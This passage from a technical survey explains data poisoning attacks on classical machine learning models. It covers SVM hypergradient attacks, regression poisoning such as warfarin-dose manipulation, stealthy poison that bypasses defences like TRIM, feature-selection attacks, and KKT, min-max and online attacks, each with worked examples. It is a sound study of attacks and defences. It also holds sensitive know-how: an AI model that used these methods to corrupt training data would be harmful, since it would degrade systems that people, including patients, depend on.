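In another experiment, Mei and Zhu showed that the best attack depends on how effort is measured. They used the number of days each year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen, from 1900 to 2000. A least-squares line through the data slopes down by 0.1 days per year, a sign of warming, and the attacker wanted a flat line. When effort was the sum of squared changes, the best attack altered almost every year a little. With 101 consecutive years and a slope of −0.1, no year has to change by more than about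 5 days. When effort was the sum of absolute changes, the best attack altered only the final year, which by the same arithmetic needs about 170 extra days of ice. An analyst would spot the second attack at once but could easily miss the first. Mei and Zhu suggest that defenders use such calculations to decide which data to inspect.

### Keeping a support vector machine at its optimum

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, had already solved the indiscriminate problem for one learner, the SVM, and Cinà and colleagues credit them with pioneering this approach. The implicit function theorem is hard to apply to the SVM because its hinge loss has a kink where y·f(x) = 1. The second derivative does not exist there, and after training, some training points normally lie exactly at the kink. Biggio and colleagues avoided this problem by using the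 structure of the SVM's solution.

A trained SVM computes

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

where K is the kernel, b shifts the boundary and αᵢ is the influence of training point i, which lies between 0 and a constant C chosen before training. At the optimum, every training point belongs to one of three groups:

- Margin vectors lie exactly on the margin, where y·f(x) = 1, and normally have an influence between 0 and C.
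- Error vectors lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, where y·f(x) is below 1, and have the maximum influence, C.
- Reserve vectors lie safely beyond the margin, where y·f(x) is above 1, and have no influence.

The sum of αᵢyᵢ over all the points must also be zero. Together, these requirements are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the solution of a constrained optimization problem.

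If the attacker moves a poisoned point x_c so slightly that no point changes group, error vectors keep influence C and reserve vectors keep influence zero. Only b and the influences of the margin vectors can change, and they must keep every margin vector exactly on the margin and the sum at zero. With s margin vectors, this gives s + 1 linear equations in s + 1 unknowns. Solving them shows how fast each αᵢ and b change as x_c moves.

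The attacker can then calculate how the output changes at each validation point k. With Q_ki standing for y_k yᵢ K(x_k, xᵢ), the gradient of the validation hinge loss is

dV/dx_c = −Σ_k [ α_c · dQ_kc/dx_c + Σᵢ Q_ki · dαᵢ/dx_c + y_k · db/dx_c ]

The outer sum covers the validation points that have some hinge loss, and the inner sum covers the margin vectors. The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of the moving point, and the other two are the effects of the SVM's adjustments to it. The final formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, so implementing it as printed would move the point the wrong way. Mei and Zhu's later formula for SVMs is simpler because it has no term for changes in α.

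The assumption that no point changes group matters a great deal, as the ten-point dataset shows. We train a linear SVM on it with C = 1 and no bias term b, so that there is only one weight to calculate. We then add one point at x with the label −1.

| Position of the added point | Weight w | Points at ±1 | Points at ±6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 1 | Margin | Reserve |
| 7 to 7.83 | 8 − x | Error | Reserve |
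| 7.83 to 19.83 | 1/6 | Error | Margin |
| 19.83 to 20.05 | 20 − x | Error | Error |
| Beyond 20.05 | −1/x | Error | Error |

As with least squares, every prediction reverses once x passes 20. But a gradient attack that began at x = 1 would never get that far, because the gradient is zero up to x = 7. In that range, the influence of the margin vectors grows just enough to cancel the pull of the added point, so w does not change. Each new row of the table begins where some point changes group, and the slope in one row does not predict the slope in the next.

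The problem is more severe in a model with one weight, because any margin vector determines that weight. With hundreds of weights, the boundary can usually still tilt in some direction while the margin vectors stay on the margin.

### The search for a harmful point

Biggio and colleagues start by copying a point from the class they want to attack and flipping its label. They then keep the label fixed and change only the features. The flipped label puts the point on the wrong side of the boundary, making it an error vector with the greatest possible influence. A correctly labelled starting point might be a reserve vector, with α_c = 0, which would make every term in the gradient zero and stop the search. They warn that the search also halts if the attack point becomes a reserve vector later.

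Each step moves the point a short, fixed distance along the gradient. Biggio and colleagues chose this over a line search, which many optimizers use to try several distances and keep the best, because long steps change the groups and make the new SVM solution slow to compute. After a short step, an incremental method can update the old solution quickly. The search ends when a step raises the validation loss by less than a set amount. The surface has many local maxima, so the result depends on the starting point, and the attacker can run the search from several.

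The same procedure works for curved boundaries. The attack point enters the gradient only through the kernel, so the attacker needs only the kernel's derivative. For a linear kernel, the derivative of K(xᵢ, x_c) with respect to x_c is xᵢ. For an RBF kernel, it is proportional to K(xᵢ, x_c) · (xᵢ − x_c), which approaches zero when the two points are far apart. Biggio and colleagues' method modifies the input directly. Earlier attacks on kernel methods designed poison in the kernel's feature space, and an attacker has no practical way to turn a point in that space into an actual image or email.

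They first tried the attack on two overlapping classes of points in a plane, with 25 training points in each class. To check the search, they retrained the SVM with the attack point at every position on a grid and mapped the resulting error. Against the linear SVM, the point moved outward until it reached a corner of the permitted box, much as the added point in the ten-point example moves to its limit. Against the RBF SVM, it stopped inside the box, at the position with the highest classification error on the map.

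### Results on handwritten digits

The main experiments used three pairs of digits from MNIST: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. For each pair, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 images, guided the attack with 500 validation images, and measured the error on about 2,000 test images per digit. Each image has 784 pixels, and a poisoned pixel had to stay within the normal brightness range. A single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

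The optimization caused much of the increase in classification error. The search begins with a flipped label, so the error at its first step is the effect of one random flip, and it was far lower than the final error. The optimization also made the images look more like their false labels. The foot of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened, and a 9 labelled as an 8 grew a rounder lower half. This might make the wrong label less obvious to a reviewer than it would be after a plain flip.

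Poisoning one image in a hundred raised the error by 10 points or more, which is over ten times ε, but this figure is the best of several attempts. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a chapter by Biggio, Nelson and others, explains that the 2012 team ran each one-point attack five times and reported the most damaging result. The team also injected points one after another, without restarts, and averaged the results over many random training sets. In these runs, the attacker had to control at least 4% to 6% of the training data to reach the same 15–20% error. That is still more than one extra error per poisoned point. The averages are a better guide to what a typical run achieves, although a real attacker who can calculate the validation loss is free to restart the search.

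The very small training sets probably inflate both results. One hundred images are too few to determine 784 weights, so a new image can push the boundary in many directions that the old images barely constrain. Biggio and colleagues attribute the high variance between runs to the small samples. Lu, Kamath and Yu, in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, later ran the attack on 7s and 1s with ε fixed at 3% and found that it did less harm as the training set grew.

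Two other choices favoured the attacker. First, the attack uses the full training set to calculate each step, which Biggio and colleagues acknowledge is generally unrealistic. They present the result as a worst case and suggest that a real attacker could collect similar data instead. Second, the attack fixes the false label in advance, which a spammer, for example, cannot do when recipients label the mail. However, adding points one at a time does not produce the strongest possible attack. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) describes a refinement that makes several passes over the poisoned points and readjusts each one while the others stay fixed.

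With digits, the attacker can also use the calculated values directly, because a list of 784 brightness values is already an image. Many applications require another step. For example, an attacker who has calculated the ideal word counts for an email still has to write a message that produces them, a problem that Biggio and colleagues left open.

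## Poisoning regression and feature selection

A regression model predicts a number, called the response, such as a drug dose or a house price. An attacker who poisons its training data can choose the features and response of each point, and the response can take any value in a range. Mei and Zhu's attack on the Lake Mendota ice record changed only responses. Researchers usually measure the damage as mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between the predicted and true responses.

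The ten-point dataset shows how much the extra freedom is worth. Treat its labels as responses and add one point at x = 6 with response y. The least-squares weight becomes

w = (20 + 6y) / 116

| Response of the added point | Weight w | MSE on the clean points |
|---|---|---|
| No point added | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| −10 | −0.34 | 3.33 |
| −100 | −5.00 | 221 |

The attacker needed four points at x = 6 to make the weight negative when the label was fixed at −1. If the attacker can also choose the response, one point at x = 6 with a response below −3.33 is enough. Moving a point's features outward eventually stopped helping, but the response appears only in the numerator of the weight, so its effect grows without limit. A single point can therefore ruin a least-squares fit if its response is unrestricted.

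For fixed features, the weight changes linearly with the response, and the MSE is a convex quadratic function of the weight. The most harmful response therefore lies at one end of the permitted range.

MSE has no upper bound, whereas classification error cannot exceed 100%. Papers on regression often report how many times the MSE grew, and that ratio cannot be compared with the poisoning fraction ε. The ratio also depends heavily on the clean model, because if its MSE is very small, even a small increase can multiply it many times.

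### Optimizing features and responses together

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, made the first systematic study of poisoning against linear regression. They scaled every feature and response to lie between 0 and 1 and kept the poison within the same limits, which caps the pull of any one point. They considered four models, each of which minimizes

average squared error + penalty strength · Ω(w)

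The models differ in the penalty Ω on the weights:

- Ordinary least squares has no penalty.
- Ridge regression uses half the sum of the squared weights.
- LASSO uses the sum of the absolute weights.
- The elastic net uses a weighted mix of the ridge and LASSO penalties.

Jagielski and colleagues started from an attack on classifiers in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015), which fixes the label and follows the hypergradient to more damaging features. To adapt it to regression, they copied random training points and replaced each response y with 1 − y. They then varied whether the attacker rounds the starting response to 0 or 1, whether it optimizes the response along with the features, and whether it measures success on separate validation data or the clean training data.

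For ordinary least squares, the gradient with respect to a poisoned point's response is proportional to the difference between the poisoned and clean models' predictions at that point. If the poisoned model already predicts a higher value than the clean model, the attacker keeps raising the response until it reaches its limit.

Jagielski and colleagues ran their experiments on three public datasets. The health care data cover 5,700 patients and their doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The loan data give interest rates on the lending platform Lending Club, and the house data give the sale prices of 1,460 houses. They took 1,400 records from each dataset and trained on a third of them. Poison made up between 4% and 20% of the mixed training set, so the highest ε was 25%. They plotted results for ridge and LASSO, averaged over five runs.

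The table gives the test MSE for LASSO on the house data. The first row is the adapted attack.

| Starting response | Optimized | Success measured on | 12% poison | 16% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − y | Features | Training data | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.054 |
| Rounded to 0 or 1 | Features | Training data | 0.080 | 0.145 | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | Both | Training data | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.052 |
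| Rounded to 0 or 1 | Both | Training data | 0.080 | 0.145 | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | Both | Validation data | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.369 |

Rounding the initial response value of each poisoning point tripled the damage at a 20% poisoning rate. Optimizing the response after that added nothing, as expected if it was already at the more damaging end of its range. The strongest attack raised the model's MSE to 0.369, which is worse than always predicting 0.5, since that would give an MSE of at most 0.25.

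Across all the experiments, the best attack raised the MSE by a factor of up to 155.7. That figure somewhat overstates the attack's typical strength, because Jagielski and colleagues picked the best combination of choices separately for each model and dataset. The house data may also be unusually easy to damage, because they have 275 features after encoding and only about 467 training records. On the loan data, the strongest LASSO attack reached an MSE of 0.038, against 0.027 for the adapted attack. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the loan data were harder to damage because a linear model fit them poorly even before poisoning.

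### A statistical attack that needs little knowledge

The most harmful points tended to lie at the corners of the permitted set, so Jagielski and colleagues also tried placing points there without computing gradients. Their statistical attack draws points from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, then rounds every feature to 0 or 1. It queries the trained model at each point and sets the response to the end of the range opposite the model's prediction. The attacker needs estimates of the mean and covariance and some access to the model, but not the training set or the learning algorithm.

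On the house data, the statistical attack took about a tenth of a second, while the optimized attack took more than five minutes. The statistical attack usually did less damage, but it matched the optimized attack on ridge regression for two datasets and beat it by 11% on LASSO for the loan data. The optimized attack can also work without the real training set. When Jagielski and colleagues used substitute data to design its poison, most results changed little, but on the house data the MSE fell by half for ridge and rose by 78% for LASSO.

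Rounding features independently can produce invalid points. These datasets represent a category, such as a neighbourhood, as a group of features of which exactly one should be 1. Rounding could place a house in three neighbourhoods or in none, and a simple validity check would reject that point. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala et al., 2025) addresses this by making each category a yes-or-no decision inside the bilevel problem. It converts the bilevel problem into a single optimization problem with integer and continuous variables, and tests the attack on house-price data.

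Gradient attacks can also miss the worst case. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) replaces the learner's optimization problem with its optimality conditions, then searches for the global worst case for ridge-penalized logistic regression.

### Damage to individual predictions

Jagielski and colleagues made the MSE figures concrete by calculating how far the optimized attack moved each patient's predicted warfarin dose. With 20% poison, the LASSO model's predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. An increase of 139% would raise the median dose of 30 mg a week to about 72 mg. With 8% poison, the predicted dose still changed by at least 75% for half the patients. Too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little allows clots, but errors this large would be obvious to any clinician who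 compared the model's doses with current practice.

A smaller attack might be more dangerous because it is easier to miss. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, added 2% poison to warfarin data, about what each of the dataset's 59 sources contributed on average. For the median of seven models, the mean absolute error rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the number of patients with an acceptable prediction (within 20% of the correct dose) fell by 21%.

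Their attack works without access to the model or the real training set. It takes similar data, finds the points whose responses are closest to either end of the permitted range, and moves each response to the opposite end. The features stay the same, so this is the regression counterpart of a label flip. Poisoning at 4% doubled the MSE of most models, averaged over 26 datasets. Huber regression, which limits the influence of points with large errors by switching from a squared to a linear loss, barely changed on the warfarin data.

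Keeping realistic features also matters for nonlinear models. Müller and colleagues found that 10% poison from the statistical attack raised a neural network's MSE only from 0.051 to 0.055. They explain that the poison lies in the corners of the feature space, where real data are rare, so a flexible model can fit both the poison and the clean data. Poison with realistic features and a wrong response directly contradicts the clean data, so the model cannot fit both.

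### Poison that stays close to the clean data

Jagielski and colleagues' own defence, TRIM, prevented most of the damage they measured. It repeatedly refits the model to the points the model predicts best and leaves out the rest. With TRIM, the MSE of ridge and LASSO was at most 1% above its clean value. But TRIM was given the exact number of points to leave out, and the attacker did not try to evade it. Müller and colleagues showed that a wrong guess at this number leaves poison in the data or discards useful clean points.

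Such defences rely on the idea that poison with a small error cannot change the model much. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) argues explicitly that poisoned points that survive must resemble the clean data, so they will barely alter the model. That is true of a few points, but an attacker can make up for smaller errors by adding more points. In the ten-point dataset, one point at x = 6 that lies 10 units below the clean line moves the weight by 0.52. Ten points at x = 6 need to be only 3.8 units below the line to do the same. Still, no number of poisoned points can pull the line past the points themselves.

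Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, built an attack around this trade-off. The attacker maximizes

a · (validation MSE) − (1 − a) · (risk of detection)

where a lies between 0 and 1. At a = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at a = 0.1 mostly about stealth. The risk term multiplies the poison's loss against two lines, one residual standard deviation above and below the clean fit. Poison lying along either line therefore counts as low risk, even though it still pulls the fit to one side. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rescale both terms, because otherwise one dominates and the poison jumps from obvious outliers to ordinary-looking points with nothing in between.

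The experiments used linear regression on four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and household energy use, and neural networks on the first two. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. Stealthier poison did less damage to an undefended model, but at a = 0.1 most of the defences, including TRIM and Huber regression, gave a higher error than no defence. Even against the most aggressive attack, some defences helped only when poison made up less than about 15% of the data.

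In an artificial example, TRIM began to fail at about 24% poison, although it was given the correct number of poisoned points. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues believe that enough poison pulls the fit so far that the clean points have the larger errors, so TRIM removes them instead of the poisoned ones. Poison rates this high are unusual in the literature, but they argue that an attacker who can compromise one sensor can often compromise many identical ones with little extra effort.

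A defence can do worse than no defence even when the attack is mild, because discarding a fifth of the data, most of it clean, can easily do more harm than the poison. The experiments give good reason to doubt TRIM's near-perfect record, but they do not show that stealthy poison does as much damage as an unrestricted attack.

### Changing which features a model keeps

Designers can also use the same penalties to select features, for example to keep only the useful ones among the hundreds of measurements a malware detector may start with. Ridge regression shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero, because its pull toward zero weakens as a weight gets smaller. LASSO's pull stays the same however small the weight is, so it sets the weights of weak features to exactly zero, which removes them from the model. With any of these methods, a designer can rank features by absolute weight and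 keep the top few.

Xiao and colleagues attacked this step by choosing poison that leads the learner to select features with the highest possible error. They treated the two classes as responses of +1 and −1 and followed the hypergradient. LASSO complicates the calculation because its penalty has a kink at zero. At the solution, the average product of a feature and the prediction errors has a magnitude equal to the penalty strength if LASSO keeps the feature, and normally a smaller one if LASSO drops it. When a poisoned point moves slightly, the dropped features stay below that threshold and their weights remain zero, so only the kept features' weights and the intercept change.

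The paper's equations omit this restriction, and for LASSO every weight can respond. The resulting direction is only approximate, but Xiao and colleagues measured the actual damage because they retrained the model after each step.

Their experiment used counts of 114 keywords in PDF files, about half of which were malicious. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000 and averaged five runs. They capped each count at 20 because an attacker could otherwise repeat a keyword without limit. When poison made up 20% of the combined training set, LASSO's classification error rose from 2% to 20%, and the errors of ridge and the elastic net rose slightly less. Copies of training files with flipped labels did much less damage. Poison designed on substitute data worked about as well as poison designed on the real training set.

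An increase of 18 points is still below ε, which was 25% here. Poisoning had a more striking effect on which features were chosen. Xiao and colleagues compared the top 30 features before and after poisoning, using an index that is 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance, about 8 shared features out of 30. Adding at most 15 poisoned files to 300, less than 5% of the total, reduced the index for LASSO almost to zero. Ridge was more robust, and Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because it spreads weight over more features, which reduces the influence of each training point.

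Correlated features help explain how a few files could do this. Suppose two keywords have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and their covariances with the label are 0.50 and 0.49. With a penalty strength of 0.1, LASSO keeps only the first keyword, because the second adds too little to offset its penalty. If poisoning swaps the two covariances and changes nothing else, LASSO keeps only the second keyword.

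| Method | Weights before | Weights after |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.40 and 0 | 0 and 0.40 |
| Ridge | 0.28 and 0.19 | 0.19 and 0.28 |

A shift of 0.01 in each covariance replaces LASSO's whole selection, while ridge keeps both features. Yet LASSO's predictions hardly change, because the keywords nearly always occur together. A low stability index can therefore overstate the practical harm, although it matters to anyone who reads the selected features as an explanation. An index of zero means that the new selection is largely unrelated to the old one. It does not support the claim by Xiao and colleagues that the attacker can "almost arbitrarily control feature selection", because the attacker may not be able to choose the replacement features.

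*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that the success of a poisoning attack on feature selection can depend on whether the attacker sees the training data. It constructs a LASSO problem in which one dropped feature is "unstable", meaning that a few poisoned points can make LASSO select it. An attacker who sees the dataset can find that feature, but one who must choose the poisoned points without seeing the dataset will almost certainly fail. There was no such gap in the PDF experiment, so hiding the training set is not a reliable defence.

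## Faster ways to solve the bilevel problem

Each step along the hypergradient takes a lot of computation because it requires training a new model and solving a system of equations in the Hessian H. For a model with p parameters, *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* reports that computing and inverting H takes on the order of p³ time and p² memory, so doubling the number of parameters makes the inversion about eight times slower. Many early attacks also optimized one poisoned point at a time, which multiplies the computation.

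Several methods reduce this computation. Some approximate the hypergradient, while others change the attacker's objective, choose the harmful model in advance, or avoid the bilevel problem altogether. Most of these methods depend on the learner being convex, and each has a drawback in exchange for its speed.

### Cheaper hypergradients

The hypergradient is −gᵀH⁻¹B, where g is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the parameters. Computing H⁻¹B first gives the response of every parameter to every feature, which is far more than the attacker needs. Solving Hv = g for a single vector v and then calculating −vᵀB takes less computation, and the same v works for every poisoned point.

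The attacker can find v with conjugate gradients, a method that improves a guess step by step and uses H only to multiply vectors. Such a product does not require the Hessian itself, because for a small number h

Hz ≈ [∇F(θ + hz) − ∇F(θ)] / h

For a model with 784 weights, H has 614,656 entries, but each product costs only two gradient calculations.

Koh and Liang (2017) used this approach in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* to estimate how a trained model would respond to a small change in one training example. They note that the estimate depends on the model not changing too much.

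Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, used the same calculation in a stronger attack. They smoothed the SVM's hinge loss, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere, and optimized only two distinct points, each copied many times. On the Enron dataset, which has 4,137 training emails, a linear SVM has a clean error of 2.9%. With ε at 3%, the attack raised the error to about 21%, while a more basic version that moved every point separately never raised it above 10%. The attack was still slow, and they could not run it on a larger dataset of film reviews.

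Back-gradient optimization removes the need to train to the minimum. It treats training as a fixed number of gradient steps, T, and differentiates through those steps:

1. Train the model for T steps, each of the form θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇F(θₜ), where η is the step size.
2. Go back through the steps from last to first, using the chain rule to add up the poisoned point's effect on the validation loss.
3. Recover the parameters at each earlier step by undoing the update, which avoids storing the whole training run in memory.

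On the ten-point dataset, this requires little training. With the added point at x = 1, the exact value of dw/dx is −0.0181. If training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.005, differentiating through five steps gives −0.0153, and through ten steps gives −0.0178. Even one step gives the correct direction, which may be accurate enough for an attacker who moves the point a short distance at a time.

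The method assumes that training consists of smooth updates that the attacker can reverse. The published algorithm undoes each step using the gradient at the parameters after the step, but the learner used the gradient at the parameters before it. The recovered path is therefore approximate, and a large step size would make it less accurate. The attacker also misses any effect that appears only after step T.

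*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* reports tests on two linear classifiers, logistic regression and Adaline (which minimizes squared error). With 100 training emails, the attack raised the error of both to as much as 30% when poison made up 15% of the training data. Poison designed against one classifier did about as much harm to the other. In a test with all ten MNIST digits and 1,000 training images, less than 6% poison almost doubled the error of logistic regression, while random label flips did much less harm. The small training sets probably helped the attacker, as in the original SVM attack.

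*Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* presents another solver and tests it on poisoning. The solver avoids the linear system by adding a penalty to the attacker's objective whenever the training gradient is not zero. The attacker can then update the poison and the parameters together, but the parameters match those of a properly trained model only if the penalty is strong enough.

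### Using the training loss as the attacker's objective

Poisoning is a bilevel problem because the attacker and the learner care about different quantities. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, simplified it by giving both sides the same one. With enough data and suitable regularization, the test loss is close to the loss on the clean training data. Because losses are never negative, the clean training loss cannot exceed the total loss on clean and poisoned data together. The attacker therefore tries to maximize this total, while the learner minimizes it:

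max over P, min over θ: (clean training loss) + (loss on P)

If the loss is convex, this min-max problem is much easier than the original one. Steinhardt and colleagues swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the attacker responds to a fixed model. The best response is to put all the poison at the permitted point where that model has the highest loss. Their algorithm repeats the following steps once for each poisoned point:

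1. Find the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model.
2. Add it to the attack.
3. Move the parameters one gradient step downhill on the average clean loss plus ε times the loss at that point.

This requires no Hessian and no retraining. For a linear classifier, the highest-loss point is the one farthest on the wrong side of the boundary, and finding it is often a simple optimization problem.

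The algorithm also gives a limit on what any attack can achieve. For any model θ, no permitted poison can push the minimized training loss above

(average clean loss) + ε · (highest loss at a permitted point)

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap between this limit and the training loss their attack produces shrinks towards zero as the number of poisoned points grows. To extend the limit to test loss, they must assume that training and test losses are close and that removing outliers from the clean data hardly changes the model.

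The permitted set must be bounded, or the highest loss would be infinite. Steinhardt and colleagues bounded it by assuming a defender who discards points too far from the centre of their class. In their first experiments, 3% poison raised a linear SVM's error on the IMDB film reviews from 12% to 23%, even though the defender knew the true class centres. On two image datasets, however, the error never exceeded 4%, even with ε at 30%. A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may include poison. On 1s and 7s from MNIST, an attack with ε at 30% moved the estimated centres enough to get harmful points past the filter, and the error rose from 1% to 40%.

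However, high training loss does not always mean high test error. Suppose the attacker adds one point at x = 6, with the label −1, to the ten-point dataset. The training loss, measured as half the sum of squared errors, rises from 2.50 to 4.66. More than two-thirds of the increase is the loss on the poisoned point, and the classifier still gets every clean point right. When there is little poison, a learner can fit the clean data despite a large error on the poisoned points.

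An attacker who uses the substitute objective can also stop too early. If x has no limit, the training loss is highest at x = 20, where the weight w is exactly zero. It can't go higher because the learner can always set w to zero, which gives a loss of 0.5 per point. An attacker who maximizes the loss on clean data instead would choose x = 41.9, where every prediction is wrong. Moving the point from 20 to 41.9 lowers the training loss because the model fits the poison better, even though it fits the clean data worse.

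Koh and colleagues found another weakness in the min-max attack when they ran it on the Enron emails. The attack produces points with high loss, which a defender can discard. Against such a defence, it reached only 10% error with ε at 3%.

### Choosing the harmful model first

An attacker who already knows which parameters the learner should end up with has a simpler task. Training stops where the gradient is zero, so the poison only has to cancel the gradient of the clean data at those target parameters:

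(sum of clean gradients at θ) + (sum of poisoned gradients at θ) = 0

Because θ is fixed, the attacker calculates the clean sum once. Koh and colleagues call their method the KKT attack, after the optimality conditions it uses, and the targets "decoy parameters".

In the ten-point dataset, suppose the attacker wants a weight of −0.05 and cannot place a point beyond 6. At that weight, the clean gradient is 80w − 20 = −24. A point at x = 6 with the label −1 adds 6 × (6w + 1) = 4.2 to the gradient, so cancelling the clean gradient takes 24/4.2, or about 5.7, copies of the point. The attacker can find this poison without retraining the model or taking gradient steps. Retraining with six copies gives a weight of −0.054, close to the target.

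Koh and colleagues prove that, for a two-class SVM or logistic regression, any parameters that a set of poisoned points can produce can also be produced by copies of just two distinct points, one in each class, without increasing the total number of poisoned points. The theorem allows fractional copies and requires the permitted set for each class to be convex, meaning that the average of any two permitted points is also permitted.

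The reason is easiest to see with the hinge loss. A poisoned point inside the margin contributes −yx to the gradient, and a point beyond the margin contributes nothing. If the attacker replaces each contributing point of one class with the average of those points, the sum of their gradients stays the same. The average is permitted because the set of permitted points is convex, and it also stays inside the margin.

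This reduces the search to two locations and the split of poisoned points between them. For an SVM with a fixed split, finding the locations is a convex problem, so the attacker tries several splits and keeps the best. Clustering the poisoned points also helps them evade detectors that look for isolated points. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but Koh and colleagues note that a little random noise would make the copies differ. The reduction is smaller with more classes, since an attack on an SVM with k classes can need k(k − 1) distinct points, or 90 for ten digit classes.

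The attacker still needs a good target. It should have a high test error but a low loss on the clean training data, because otherwise the learner will probably find other parameters that fit the mixed data better. Koh and colleagues generate candidates with a rule of thumb:

1. Train a model on the clean data.
2. Take the test examples that this model fits worst and flip their labels.
3. Add several copies of them to the clean data and train again.

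The resulting model has learned some wrong labels, but this should only slightly reduce its accuracy on the training data because the chosen examples were already hard to fit. (In describing the experiments, the paper instead selects examples by the loss on their flipped labels, which would favour different ones.) Varying the selection threshold and the number of copies gave 99 candidate models for the Enron emails. Koh and colleagues dropped any that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than another candidate, then used each of the remaining 48 as the target of an attack. Attacks sometimes did more damage when they aimed for a more harmful model and fell slightly short than when they exactly produced a less harmful one.

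They also used these targets to repair the min-max attack. The revised version still searches for points with high loss under the current model, but accepts only those with low loss under the target. Training on these points moves the model towards the target, and once it gets there, the points no longer have unusually high loss.

The table compares the attacks on linear SVMs at ε = 3%. Each attack was tested separately against five defences that each discarded 5% of every class, and the table shows the lowest error it achieved. The influence attack, which uses conjugate gradients, scores lower here than its earlier 21% because Koh and colleagues kept every attack's estimate of the defence fixed as the poisoned points moved.

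| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max with targets | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The KKT attack was more than 600 times faster than the influence attack, even though the influence attack used a graphics processor. On Enron, both methods that used targets added about 20 percentage points of error, nearly seven times ε. The min-max attack handles many classes more easily because it also picks each new point's label. With all ten MNIST digits, it raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7%.

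These errors may be somewhat high because the attacker used the test set both to build the targets and to choose the best one. The attacker also knew the learner. When Koh and colleagues changed the learner's loss function or stopped its training after a single pass, the attacks still worked against every defence except the one that discards high-loss points, which then removed much of the damage.

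### Adding points until the model reaches the target

The KKT attack requires the attacker to fix the number of poisoned points in advance, and it offers no guarantee that the trained model will come close to the target. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, proposed an attack that adds points one at a time:

1. Train a model on the clean data and the poison so far.
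2. Find the permitted point whose loss under this model exceeds its loss under the target by the most.
3. Add that point and repeat.

If the largest difference in step 2 is close to zero, the current model fits every permitted point almost as well as the target does, and the attacker can stop. For the ten-point dataset with a target of −0.05 and a limit of 6, the attack keeps adding copies of the point at x = 6. The weight falls from 0.25 to 0.12, 0.05, 0.01, −0.02 and −0.04, and reaches −0.054 with the sixth copy.

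Suya and colleagues prove that, with a convex loss and suitable regularization, this procedure converges to any target that training on some permitted data could produce. After T points, the largest loss difference is at most on the order of (log T)/T. The bound is smaller when the target has a low loss on the clean data, which supports the way Koh and colleagues choose their targets.

The attack retrains the model for every point, one of the time-consuming steps that the KKT attack avoids. Adding two copies at a time roughly halved the running time in one experiment and reduced the attack's success by at most 0.7%.

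Suya and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the number of points that any attack needs to produce a given model. For training to produce the target model, its total loss must be lower than that of every alternative. If an alternative fits the clean data better, the poison has to make up the difference, and each point can contribute only a limited amount. In the ten-point dataset, the clean loss is 6.1 at the target of −0.05 and 5.0 at w = 0. A permitted point can add at most 0.255 more loss at w = 0 than at the target, so the attacker needs at least 1.1/0.255 ≈ 4.3 points, which rounds up to five. Comparing the target with the clean weight of 0.25 instead proves only that two are necessary. Because the bound depends on the alternative chosen, Suya and colleagues calculate it for every model that their attack passes through.

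They compared their attack with the KKT attack on the MNIST 1s and 7s and on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 photos of dogs and fish that a neural network had converted into 2,048 features. Both attacks had the same targets and the same number of points, and the learner had no defence. The table gives the results for the most harmful target in each case.

| Learner | Dataset | Poisoned points | ε | Clean accuracy | After KKT attack | After online attack |
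|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | MNIST 1–7 | 6,192 | 48% | 98.9% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| SVM | Dogfish | 169 | 9% | 98.5% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST 1–7 | 3,907 | 30% | 99.1% | 97.1% | 87.1% |
| Logistic regression | Dogfish | 181 | 10% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 72.5% |

Against SVMs, the KKT and online attacks did similar damage. Against logistic regression, the KKT attack barely worked, even though the two-point theorem guarantees that two suitable points exist for that learner. Finding them is no longer a convex problem, and the search failed. The online attack also has a non-convex step, finding the point with the largest loss difference, but this was much easier in practice.

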